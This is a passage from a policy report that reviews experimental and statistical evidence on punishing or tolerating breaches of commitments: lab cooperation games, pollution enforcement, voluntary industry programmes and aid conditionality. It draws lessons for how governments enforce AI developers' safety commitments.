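| Always defect | Not applicable | **3.73** | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |

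The figures in bold are the highest among the strategies that people used. Whenever cooperation was worth sustaining, the best of these strategies let an isolated defection pass and punished after two in a row. Its advantage over tit-for-tat, which punishes at once and briefly, was small, at about 2% with a benefit of 8. A player who stopped cooperating for good after one defection did much worse, earning 19% less than the best strategy. The case against expelling a signatory for a first breach is therefore stronger than the case against giving it a mild, temporary sanction.

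Players who never punished lost about 5% when the benefit was 8, and 23% when it was 4. They still did fairly well in the first case because most of their partners were cooperative anyway.

Most lenient players seem to have counted defections rather than forgiving at random, as generous tit-for-tat does. A counting rule is easier to explain, but also easier to exploit. Against a partner who punishes only two defections in a row, a player can defect every other round and never deliberately trigger the punishment. The researchers calculated that when the benefit was 8, a player who defected in the first round and was lenient afterwards would have earned 0.2% more than the best strategy in use. With a benefit of 4, another strategy of this kind would have earned about 5% more. They found no sign that anyone used either strategy. A company with more time and money at stake might well do so if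 a government made it known that first breaches would go unpunished.

FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, records one successful replication of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. They counted a replication as successful if the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. This result supports the experiment in general but doesn't confirm the whole ranking of strategies, in which several differences are very small.

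### When members are free to leave

Players in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment could not leave a partner who punished them. In a 2006 paper, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested what happens when people can. They put 84 people into seven groups of twelve for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between two communities, one with sanctions and one without. Each person then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions within each community by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning community could then spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

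Only 37% of people chose the sanctioning community in the first round. Its members earned less on average than the others in the early rounds, partly because punishment is expensive for both sides, but they earned more after the fifth round. By the last round 93% had joined, and they contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with 3.2 in the other community.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The profit columns show how much more or less members of the sanctioning community earned per round than members of the other community.

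| Laboratory | Share choosing sanctions, first round | Share choosing sanctions, last round | Difference in profit, first round | Difference in profit, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 37% | 93% | −5.1 | +9.5 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | −8.1 | +6.2 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | −8.3 | +8.5 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | −10.4 | +1.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | −8.7 | +7.8 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | −8.8 | +4.5 |
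| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | −11.1 | +4.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | −10.0 | +8.9 |

Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Oxford and Warsaw did not, because the last-round difference in profit was not statistically significant in either, and too few people in Oxford had joined the sanctioning community. The original participants had been reluctant to choose sanctions at first, but in all seven laboratories more than half chose them from the start.

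These results count against the fear that sanctions drive members away. In every laboratory, more people belonged to the sanctioning community at the end than at the beginning, although leaving was free and the early rounds were costly. The results are weaker evidence of how a punished individual reacts. Lo Iacono and colleagues estimate that punishment raised a person's contribution in the next round, but they could calculate this only for people who stayed after being punished.

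The sanctioning community grew because punishment made membership more valuable. The value of membership, V, was fixed in this report's earlier formal example, but in the experiment it rose as free-riders began to contribute, because members shared the proceeds only among themselves. AI safety commitments only partly work this way. If the remaining signatories of the White House Accord prevent a disaster that would have brought harsh regulation on the whole industry, a developer that quit the Accord also benefits, and may gain more than they do because it hasn't paid for the precautions. A government that wants sanctions to attract members therefore has to offer benefits that stop when a company leaves, as the European Commission does with its lighter treatment of companies that sign the EU code.

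Cooperation also seems to need the ability to punish. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes further experiments that tested punishment and reward separately. A community that could only punish did as well as one that could do both, while in a community that could only reward, contributions started fairly high and then declined. Cooperators mostly rewarded people who were already cooperating, so free-riders had little reason to change. In another experiment, newcomers learned how earlier groups had fared. They were less reluctant to join the punishing community, reached full cooperation sooner and needed less punishment. A government could try something similar by publishing what happened after earlier breaches, which it can't do if it handles them all in private.

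In all these communities, members punished one another, and some people in such experiments punish cooperators as well as free-riders. In an experiment by the economist Ernst Fehr and a co-author, punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges made the decisions. This is a reason to give the power to sanction to a government or an independent body rather than to rival developers, who have a motive to hurt one another.

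### Inspection and tolerated breaches

Everyone in Gürerk's experiments could see what everyone else had contributed, but a regulator usually has to inspect to find out. Harrington's scheme is meant to get more compliance from a small number of inspections by treating a firm more strictly after a breach. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) compared it in the laboratory with random inspection, which ignores a person's record, and with a later scheme by Lana Friesen, which also moves people between groups according to their inspection results. They found a trade-off between high compliance and few inspections, so a regulator that adopts such a scheme to save inspections should expect to lose some compliance.

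Cason and Gangadharan found that participants responded less sharply than Harrington's model predicts. They could explain this by assuming that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not always. A common formula puts the chance of complying at 1/(1 + e^(c − g)), where c is the cost of complying and g is the gain from complying. In the earlier example of Harrington's scheme, c was 5 and g was 5.25, so a firm that always chose the more profitable option would always comply in the strict group. Under the formula, it would comply only 56% of the time. If g rose to 7, compliance would reach 88%, and if g fell to 4, it would still be 27%. These numbers depend on how much randomness the formula assumes, but they suggest that a sanction should outweigh the cost of complying by a comfortable margin, because one that only just outweighs it will often fail. They also suggest that a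 sanction that falls slightly short can still produce some compliance.

The best evidence on real firms comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. The regulator normally chose which plants to visit. For a randomly chosen set of plants, the experiment raised inspections to the minimum that the rules prescribed and assigned the extra visits at random. The paper of the same name, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports that these plants became more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution standards, but that compliance rose only slightly.

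The extra inspections did little because they often went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose freely, half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. It also kept most of its costly penalties for extreme polluters, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear. In an early version of the study from 2014, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost plants about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the comparison group, because random visits were less likely to reach an extreme polluter. In simulations for the final version, they calculated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This last figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the small rise in compliance, which the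 researchers observed directly.

Tolerating small breaches was therefore useful in Gujarat because it freed inspectors to pursue large ones. The researchers also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. The regulator presumably misjudged some serious polluters and left them alone. A few random inspections could help a regulator find such mistakes, even if they achieve less per visit.

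Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a government doesn't need to ignore any of them to save inspectors' time. It could instead apply the lesson to each company's promises, and deal with the security of model weights before it pursues a badly formatted report. In the Gujarat experiment, citations more than doubled with little effect on compliance, so outside auditors may change little at AI companies if no one acts on the serious breaches they find.

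### How far the results apply to AI developers

Participants in Fudenberg and colleagues' study earned $22 on average for a session of about 90 minutes, and typically took 1.3 seconds to make a decision. An AI developer can spend months on a decision and pay lawyers to look for weaknesses in the government's approach. The lenient strategies did well partly because nobody exploited them, so the results seem to overstate how well leniency would work with AI developers.

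Companies may also differ from individuals in how much guilt or embarrassment affects them. The Haifa fine could backfire because parents had felt some obligation to the teachers. If a company never felt obliged to keep its promise, a small fine would deter too little, but it would not weaken any sense of duty. Voting for a mild penalty may also help less among companies, because its benefit depended on people's willingness to do their share when others did.

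The laboratory participants knew the exact rules, including how often accidents happened and what a punishment would cost. A government has to guess how many of a developer's breaches are accidental, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate that number. The original sanctioning communities became more profitable after about five rounds, which took minutes. If a round corresponds to the release of a major AI model, the same adjustment could take years, and a government would have to keep imposing sanctions throughout while signatories complained and perhaps left.

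The plants in Gujarat were real businesses with money at stake, but they could not escape the regulator by resigning from an agreement. Gürerk's participants could leave, but they could return in the next round without penalty. In all these experiments, a breach lost the others a few points, took up some of a teacher's time or added some pollution, but it never made it impossible for everyone to continue.

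## Statistical studies of firms whose breaches were punished or let pass

Economists have used the pollution records of American factories to compare how firms behaved after a regulator punished a breach with how they behaved when it punished nobody. These records cover much longer periods than laboratory games, which last an hour or two and so can't show what happens when an authority lets breaches pass for years. Paper mills broke their pollution limits less often in the year after a fine, but much of the improvement had disappeared a year later. Members of voluntary programmes without sanctions have often done no better than firms that never joined, although a fair comparison is harder to make for these programmes.

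### One fine and its effect on other mills

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills, using records from 1988 to 1996. Each mill's permit limited two common pollutants in its wastewater, and the mill had to report its discharges every month. State agencies regulated most mills, and regional offices of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated the rest. These authorities let most breaches pass. The records contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

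In the year after a mill was fined, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. About 12 in every 1,000 monthly readings normally broke the limit, so in a typical state the number would drop to about four. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. Shimshack and Ward attribute a 64% reduction to the regulator's tougher reputation, which affected every mill in the state. Any further effect on the fined mill raised the total to only 67%, and the difference could have been due to chance.

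The effect then faded. In the second year after a fine, violations were about 27% lower than they would otherwise have been, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. This fading is the closest the study comes to measuring tolerance directly. A mill that sees no new fines for a year or two seems to conclude that the regulator has relaxed.

The size of a fine mattered much less than whether the regulator imposed one. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by a further 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%. Formal orders and notices of non-compliance, which carried no fine, had no detectable effect on the mill that received them or on its neighbours. An extra inspection reduced violations only briefly, and by less than an extra fine, so finding more breaches achieved little by itself, as in the Indian inspection experiment.

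Shimshack and Ward mainly compared the same mills at times with and without a recent fine in their state. They also controlled for the season, industry conditions and each mill's general record. A much cruder calculation gave nearly the same result, with violation rates 62% lower in years after a fine than in other years. But there were only 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 authorities. An agency that starts to impose fines may also have a new director who calls mill managers and tightens permits, in which case some of the apparent effect of the fines would come from those changes.

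Regulators may also impose fines after unusually bad spells, which would have ended anyway. The researchers corrected for this in the case of inspections but not fines. They argue that fines needed no correction because they usually came more than five months after the violation, while unusual runs of violations died out within about three months. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't rule out slower changes in how well a state's mills were run.

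The mills also reported their own pollution, so a fine might have led them to hide violations. The researchers found no sign of this. After a fine, mills reported about the same compliance whether or not an inspector was present, and their employees risked prison for false reports. A mill could still have cleaned up for an inspector's visit, since the mills usually knew about visits in advance.

Shimshack and Ward later found, in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, that fines also led many plants already well within their limits to reduce their discharges further, even when the regulator had fined another plant. A regulator that looks only at whether a fine reforms the offender will therefore miss most of its benefit. If a state fines one of its ten mills and all ten respond equally, nine-tenths of the improvement comes from the other nine. Most of the harm from tolerating a breach may likewise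 come from other firms.

AI developers watch one another at least as closely as paper mills do. But a paper mill could not withdraw from its permit and keep operating, so the study cannot show whether a fine would have made any mill withdraw if it had been free to.

### Leniency that ends with a second breach

The mills' regulators mostly tolerated breaches without any announced plan. Under American air pollution law, the EPA has a system that treats first breaches gently and repeated or serious ones harshly. It classes each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a high-priority violator. High-priority violators face more inspections, higher fines and strict deadlines, and can leave that status only by resolving all their outstanding violations.

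One Texas oil refinery had a record of minor violations before 2011, when a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other compounds. It became a high-priority violator. The next year it had a small release much like those before the leak, but the fine was twice as large. The refinery eventually made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and it returned to ordinary treatment in 2013.

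Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this system using over 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. They inferred from plants' reactions how burdensome inspections, fines and high-priority status were compared with investing in cleaner equipment. They then simulated how the same plants would behave under other systems of fines.

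| Simulated policy | Average fine per plant per quarter | Plants that are high-priority violators | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | $320 | 1.4% | $1.53 million |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | 30.8% | $4.04 million |
| Same fine for all violators, pollution damage unchanged | $1,980 | 2.8% | $1.53 million |
| Fines doubled for high-priority violators | $360 | 1.0% | $1.48 million |
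| Fines equal to the damage caused by violating | $55,240 | 1.7% | $1.32 million |

If the EPA stopped escalating and treated all violators alike, pollution damage would rise by 164% for the same total fines. To keep damage where it was, fines would have to rise by 519%. As Harrington described, plants have an incentive to avoid or escape stricter treatment. Fines for high-priority violators were about 13 times those for regular violators, while their pollution did about 1.7 times as much damage.

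The gains from escalation varied by industry. Without it, keeping damage constant would require fines about four times as high for utilities and almost 12 times as high for mining. Making the existing system harsher would add little, since doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduced damage by only about 3%.

Leniency towards first breaches also leads to more pollution damage. In the simulation, fines equal to the full damage cut that damage by almost 14% and halved the share of regular violators. Blundell and colleagues conclude that the existing system deliberately deters first breaches too little so that it can deter repeat breaches more. The EPA has reason to accept this because political pressure, bankruptcy law and legal caps limit the fines it can impose.

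No regulator tried the alternative systems during the study, so the comparisons are simulated and depend on plants behaving as the model predicts. The model fits the existing numbers of violators and inspections well, but it predicts an average fine of $320, while the records show $180. The $4.04 million figure is also uncertain, since the estimates are compatible with values from about $2 million to $6 million. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked detailed pollution data for most plants and had to keep the inspection policy fixed. Their simulation without escalation also removed the other burdens of high-priority status, such as close oversight, so the 164% isn't the effect of changing fines alone.

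Even in the first stage of the American system, a regular violator faces more inspections and must resolve its violations to return to compliance. A government that ignored a developer's first breach, without requiring a repair or threatening harsher treatment, would copy only the part of this system that requires no effort from the regulator.

### The American enforcement suspension of 2020

On 26 March 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, testing and reporting where it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. To qualify, a plant had to document its decisions, show how the pandemic had caused the breach and return to compliance as quickly as possible. Intentional crimes remained punishable. The policy ended on 31 August, according to the EPA's *Frequent Questions About the Temporary COVID-19 Enforcement Policy*. Because this grace period, with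 an excuse that plants had to prove, applied across the country at once, it offered a rare chance to see what firms do when a regulator announces leniency.

*The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Persico and Johnson, 2021) compared counties by their number of plants that federal law requires to report toxic chemical releases to a public register. If leniency led plants to pollute more, air quality should have worsened most in counties with many such plants. After the announcement, pollution in these counties rose by 11.8% relative to counties with fewer.

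Their earlier discussion paper, *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (2020), explains the design. It compares the third of counties with the most registered sites, at least six each, with counties that had one to five. It covers the month before and the month after the announcement, and adjusts for stay-at-home orders and for the drop in travel, measured from mobile phones. The difference was 0.82 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. Government monitors took the readings, so plants that stopped reporting could not distort them.

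This method assumes that pollution in both groups of counties would otherwise have moved in parallel. The pandemic makes that hard to defend, because it changed traffic, electricity use and factory output within weeks, and in different ways in industrial and rural counties. Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* reported that particle levels had not risen after 26 March in any of the three previous years. That makes an ordinary spring pattern unlikely, but a comparison with years before the pandemic can't rule out the pandemic's own effects. State agencies also reduced their enforcement in 2020, so the EPA's announcement may explain only part of the rise.

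The EPA's administrator, Andrew Wheeler, rejected the study, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. The agency had maintained that its policy was about paperwork, but Persico pointed out that civil enforcement depends largely on that paperwork, because plants report their own pollution. Her argument is reasonable, since a plant that doesn't have to report has less to fear from exceeding its limit. But the study doesn't identify any plant that did so, and no one has shown how many plants in these counties claimed the excuse.

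A smaller study of California, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, compared individual counties. It tentatively concluded that the oil industry may have polluted as much after the state's shutdown as before it, possibly because of the suspension, but found too little evidence to say the same of manufacturing. Because the study covered so few counties, any local event could have produced the result.

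The effect on reporting is clearer than the effect on emissions. *More Permission to Pollute*, by EDGI, a network that monitors American environmental data, found that 325 facilities claimed the pandemic exemption for their water pollution reports, while 16,550 filed late or not at all. Most of the late or missing reports came from facilities that had not asked to be excused. They may have been short of staff, or they may have inferred that nobody would chase them. Reporting also fell in oil and gas regions of Texas and Oklahoma that had not shut down.

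EDGI also found 20% fewer reported violations of water pollution law in 2020 than in 2019, about 20,000 instead of 25,000. The drop may be due entirely to missing reports rather than to leniency improving compliance, because a facility that files no report cannot report a violation. SkyTruth's *EPA’s temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022) describes a similar drop in pollution reports that might have the same cause. Experts quoted in PBS's *Thousands allowed to bypass environmental rules in pandemic* doubted that anyone could ever fully measure the harm, because the suspension had also relaxed monitoring.

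A government that tolerates breaches of AI commitments should therefore be least willing to excuse missing reports and tests. Without them, it may be unable to tell whether firms are keeping their other promises, and may mistake a lack of bad news for good behaviour.

A longer period of weak enforcement may now provide better evidence, partly because it did not begin in the same month as a pandemic. Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, found that the federal government filed 76% fewer civil lawsuits against polluters in cases referred by the EPA in the first year of the second Trump administration than in Biden's first year. Settlements fell from 186 in 2013 to 40 in 2025. These figures measure enforcement but do not yet show how plants responded to it.

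### Poor performers in voluntary programmes

Pollution law covers every plant, but firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme. Those with the worst records may have the most to gain, because membership can improve a firm's reputation at little cost if nobody checks what it does. Economists call the tendency of such firms to join adverse selection, and it makes a simple comparison between members and other firms misleading.

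Suppose that members emit 150 units of pollution each when they join and other firms emit 100. Five years later, members emit 120 and the others 80. Members still pollute more, but both groups have cut their pollution by 20%, so the programme appears to have had no effect. Comparing changes instead of levels helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Dirty firms often have cheap improvements left to make, so members might improve faster even without the programme. They might also improve more slowly, if the managers who let pollution get so high were still in charge.

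Among AI developers, selection may work in the opposite direction. The first companies to sign the White House commitments in 2023 probably already did much of what they promised, as Wang and colleagues suspected. If so, a good record among signatories would be no better evidence of the effect of signing than a bad record among chemical companies.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied case. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, transport and emergency planning. For more than a decade they assessed their own progress without having to get outside audits, and the association did not expel members for falling short.

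In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other American chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They measured each plant's toxic emissions against those of similar plants. Members were dirtier than comparable firms to begin with, and King and Lenox found no evidence that they improved faster after joining; if anything, they improved more slowly.

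Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated that members' plants raised their pollution by 15.9% on average compared with statistically similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership seems to have delayed members' reductions by roughly four years.

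Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for the kind of firm that joined, but their correction depends on assumptions about why firms joined, not all of which can be tested. For example, a firm that expected its production to grow might have joined to calm its neighbours, and its pollution would have risen with or without the programme. Both studies also relied on plants' own reports of their emissions, so members that kept more careful records could look worse than they were.

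Two studies with different methods found no benefit from a programme that tolerated breaches for more than ten years. One explanation is that membership protected firms from criticism and so reduced the pressure on them to improve. A simpler one is that the codes required very little, and the evidence cannot distinguish between the two.

In the 2000s the association began requiring members to be certified by outside auditors. Emissions from American chemical plants had already been falling for years, so to test whether auditing reduced them further, researchers would need to compare members with similar non-members before and after the change. They would also have to allow for other reforms at about the same time, such as new security rules after the attacks of September 2001.

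### Expulsion and outside inspection

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash examined which firms joined Responsible Care and three other trade association programmes. Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms in its industry, but programmes that could expel members for non-compliance did not show the same pattern. Lenox and Nash concluded that even the possibility of expulsion may deter poor performers from joining for the sake of appearances.

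The comparison covers only four programmes, in industries including chemicals, forestry and textiles. Forestry companies' customers may have cared more about the environment, which could have attracted cleaner members whatever the rules on expulsion. The study also deals mainly with who joins, so it can't show that a threat of expulsion makes existing members behave better. It supports governments including the power to expel in the original text of a new AI commitment. Adding it later would be harder, because members that joined only for the reputation would have reason to object.

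In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when American plants kept a promise to the EPA to police themselves. The EPA reduces penalties for firms that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. The study covered plants subject to the federal air pollution law from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep it.

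The results seem to favour close inspection and a fairly gentle approach, much as responsive regulation recommends. But the plants that promised under threat were probably the ones already in trouble, so the threat may not be what weakened their commitment. All the plants, threatened or not, were also subject to a law with real penalties, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing could not replace ordinary enforcement. On this evidence, a new promise deserves the least trust when it comes from a developer with a poor record and replaces one that the developer broke.

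### The European carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 grams by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The agreement carried no fine, but the Commission made clear it would consider legislation if the industry missed the target.

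ACEA reached its interim target for 2003, but progress then slowed. The Commission reported regularly on the industry's progress and urged carmakers to do more, but waited until 2007 to announce that it would propose a law. By 2008 the average new car in the European Union emitted about 154 grams, which meant carmakers had delivered roughly 70% of the reduction they promised.

The law followed in 2009. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars. A manufacturer that missed its target by five grams would at first pay €235 for every car it sold. Average emissions fell below 130 grams in 2013 and reached about 120 grams in 2015. They fell by almost five grams a year between 2008 and 2015, compared with about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008.

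No similar European market kept the voluntary agreement after 2009, so there is no comparison group to show whether the Commission had been too patient. Expensive fuel in 2008, a recession that pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and new emissions-based car taxes in several countries could explain some of the improvement. The official figures also overstate the improvement, because they come from laboratory tests. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, the gap between those tests and emissions on the road grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015. A stronger sanction may have given manufacturers more reason to exploit the test.

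Another weakness of the 1998 agreement, made worse by patience, was that it set a target for the industry as a whole. A carmaker that fell behind faced no penalty and could hope that others would make up the difference. The Commission had no individual breach to punish and could respond only by legislating for everyone, which it did more than ten years after the original promise. The AI commitments are better in this respect because each company makes its own promises, so outsiders can identify which one has failed.

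The period of tolerance was partly useful, because the Commission collected years of emissions data and could cite a missed public target when it proposed the law. A government may reasonably tolerate a shortfall for a while if it uses the time to prepare a credible alternative, but carmakers' progress slowed during the years when no such alternative had been proposed.

### Removal from the UN Global Compact

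The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members must regularly publish a report on their progress. The Compact has removed thousands of companies that repeatedly failed to report, and it publishes their names. It does not remove a company merely for reporting poor performance, and it does not audit the reports.

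Removing members that fail to report automatically raises the compliance rate among those that remain. If 70 of 100 members report and the Compact removes the other 30, compliance rises from 70% to 100% even though no company has changed its behaviour. To find out whether the threat of removal works, researchers would need to know how many members reported because of it and how those that left behaved afterwards.

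*“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (2015), by Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash, covers the conduct of almost 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Members of the UN Global Compact did worse than non-members on costly and fundamental matters, and improved only on more superficial ones. Selection could partly explain this, because companies under attack for their labour or environmental record had good reason to seek association with the United Nations. Still, the result is what one would expect from a programme that punishes members only for failing to report. A rule that expelled AI developers only for failing to publish a safety framework would probably produce more frameworks but give members little reason to make them stricter.

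## Aid conditions and what donors did when they were not met

Foreign aid donors have more leverage than the Global Compact because they can withhold money that poor governments badly need. Since about 1980 they have lent billions of dollars to governments that promised to change their economic policies in return. Many of those governments broke their promises, and the donors usually kept paying or stopped only briefly.

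### How conditional lending works

Most of the evidence concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for development. In 1980 the Bank began offering structural adjustment loans, which support a government's general budget in return for reforms such as reducing a deficit or freeing crop prices. The lender pays in instalments, called tranches. It may demand some reforms before it pays anything, and it reviews the borrower's progress before each later tranche. If the borrower has missed a condition, the lender can hold back the tranche, cancel the rest of the loan or grant a waiver, which excuses the breach and lets the payment go ahead.

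According to Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, the IMF usually suspends payments automatically when a country misses a measurable target, such as a minimum level of central bank reserves. Its Executive Board, which represents the member governments, then has to approve any resumption and can relax the targets first. Political favours therefore mainly affect how long a suspension lasts.

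Paying a loan in tranches protects the lender only while enough of the loan remains unpaid. Suppose a government is offered a loan of 150 in three tranches of 50, and it values the political support it would lose by reforming at 60. It would reform to get the full 150. If it can delay the reform until the last review, however, only 50 remains unpaid, so it takes the first two tranches and gives up the third. The lender could demand the whole reform before paying anything, but the government could still reverse it afterwards.

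### Why donors pay anyway

The Samaritan's dilemma is the problem of a helper who cares about the recipient and therefore cannot credibly refuse to help. Svensson (2000) applied it to aid in *When is foreign aid policy credible?*. He argued that donors send money partly according to need, and that governments expecting this have little incentive to make their poor better off.

This example uses invented numbers. The poor in each of two countries, A and B, have an income of 20, and a donor has 10 to divide between them. Reform would raise the income of a country's poor by 6. It would also anger powerful groups, which would harm the government by the equivalent of 4. Each government cares about both its poor and this harm to itself.

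- If neither country reforms, the donor gives each 5, and the poor in both have 25.
- If only A reforms, its poor have 26 before aid, while B's have 20. The donor evens this out by giving 2 to A and 8 to B, so both have 28. A's poor have gained only 3 from a reform that cost their government 4, so A does better not to reform.
- If only B reforms, A's poor have 28 without any effort by A. If A reformed too, they would have 31, which is again a gain of 3 for a cost of 4.

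Neither country reforms, and the poor stay at 25. If both had reformed, the poor would have 31, and each government would be better off even after the cost of 4.

The donor could announce that it will give nothing to a country that doesn't reform. If A believed this, it would reform. But if A refuses, the donor must either pay or leave the neediest people with only 20. It pays, as A's government expected. Economists call such a threat time-inconsistent, because the donor no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes.

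Svensson suggested that donors could do better by tying aid or giving part of the budget to an agency that cares less about poverty. In the example, an agency that always gave each country 5, however poor its people were, would let A's poor keep the full gain of 6, so both countries would reform and the poor would be better off. In the preliminary paper *Samaritan Agents*, Hagen (2003) showed that in some cases the donor should instead choose an agency that cares more about poverty, so the remedy depends on the model's assumptions.

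Donors also have self-interested reasons to keep paying when conditions are not met. Berlinschi (2014) notes that the World Bank almost never cancels a programme, even when non-compliance is obvious. One explanation is defensive lending, in which a lender keeps lending so that the borrower can repay its old debts. Another is pressure to spend the budget. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, quote a former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency, who wrote that boards and parliamentary committees notice unspent money and may cut the next year's allocation. By the time anyone evaluates the results, most of the responsible officials have changed jobs.

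Political alliances can override the conditions. Pakistan lost access to IMF money after it tested a nuclear weapon, and regained it in 2001 when it agreed to help the United States against the Taliban. Stone points out that Pakistan's economic management was poor throughout.

Several of these pressures can arise at once, as they did in Ghana in 1992, according to Ravi Kanbur, who had represented the World Bank there. The government broke its budget conditions by giving public employees a pay rise of about 80% before an election, and the Bank held back a payment. Other donors had made their own aid depend on the Bank's programme, so their money stopped too, and companies with government contracts worried that their bills would go unpaid. Donors and companies pressed the Bank to release the payment, and it soon reached a compromise with the government.

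### Kenya's repeated promise

Kenya became the standard example of how a borrower can exploit this tolerance. The economist Paul Collier reported in *The Failure of Conditionality* (1997) that over fifteen years the Kenyan government sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times, and reversed it each time after receiving the money. According to CorpWatch's *Africa*, a report on a later World Bank study, Kenya received $3 billion in return for policy reforms between 1976 and 1996. The government often agreed to far-reaching reforms when it was desperate for money and then did not carry them out. *Kenya's reform experience* likewise concludes that the government achieved little until the 1990s.

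By tolerating the breaches, the Bank gave Kenya a reason not to finish the reform, because once it was complete, Kenya could no longer promise it in return for more aid. An AI developer could similarly promise the same safety measure at one summit after another and get good publicity each time.

One country's behaviour can't show how common this was. But Collier, in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality*, similarly concluded that across World Bank lending in general, governments that changed their policies did so by choice and not because of loan conditions.

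### What predicted successful reform

Dollar and Svensson studied reform programmes that the World Bank supported between 1980 and 1995. The Bank's evaluation department, which is independent of the Bank's management, judged that 36% of them had failed. The table compares averages for the 182 loans that had the fullest data.

| | Successful programmes | Failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an elected government | 50% | 32% |
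| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Weeks of staff time on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Weeks of staff time on supervision | 69 | 101 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |

Successful and failed programmes had almost the same number of conditions, but very different politics. Dollar and Svensson estimated that a programme had a 95% chance of success under a newly elected government, compared with about 65% under an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years. Political factors alone were enough to classify 75% of 220 programmes correctly, a modest improvement on the roughly 64% that would be correct if every programme were predicted to succeed.

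Failed programmes received much more supervision than successful ones, probably because staff spent more time on loans that were already in trouble. The study corrected for this by using factors, such as the country's population, that affected how much staff time a loan received but had no apparent effect on its success. After this correction, neither preparation nor supervision made a detectable difference to whether a programme succeeded.

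Dollar and Svensson's study can't show that conditions don't work, because lenders paid out almost all adjustment loans in full even when the borrower had broken the conditions. The study was therefore mostly comparing longer and shorter lists of unenforced conditions. It also had no reforms without loans for comparison, so it couldn't show whether the money itself helped. The results suggest that a lender gains little by adding conditions or supervisors if it is going to pay anyway.

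### Lenient treatment of favoured borrowers

Some borrowers lost money when they broke conditions. Kilby's *The political economy of conditionality* (2009) covers 97 countries with World Bank adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005. Kilby could not see the conditions of each loan, so he used inflation and the exchange rate to judge whether a government was following typical ones. He counted a country as a friend of the United States if, in the previous year, it had sided with the United States more often on UN votes that the State Department considered important than on UN votes in general.

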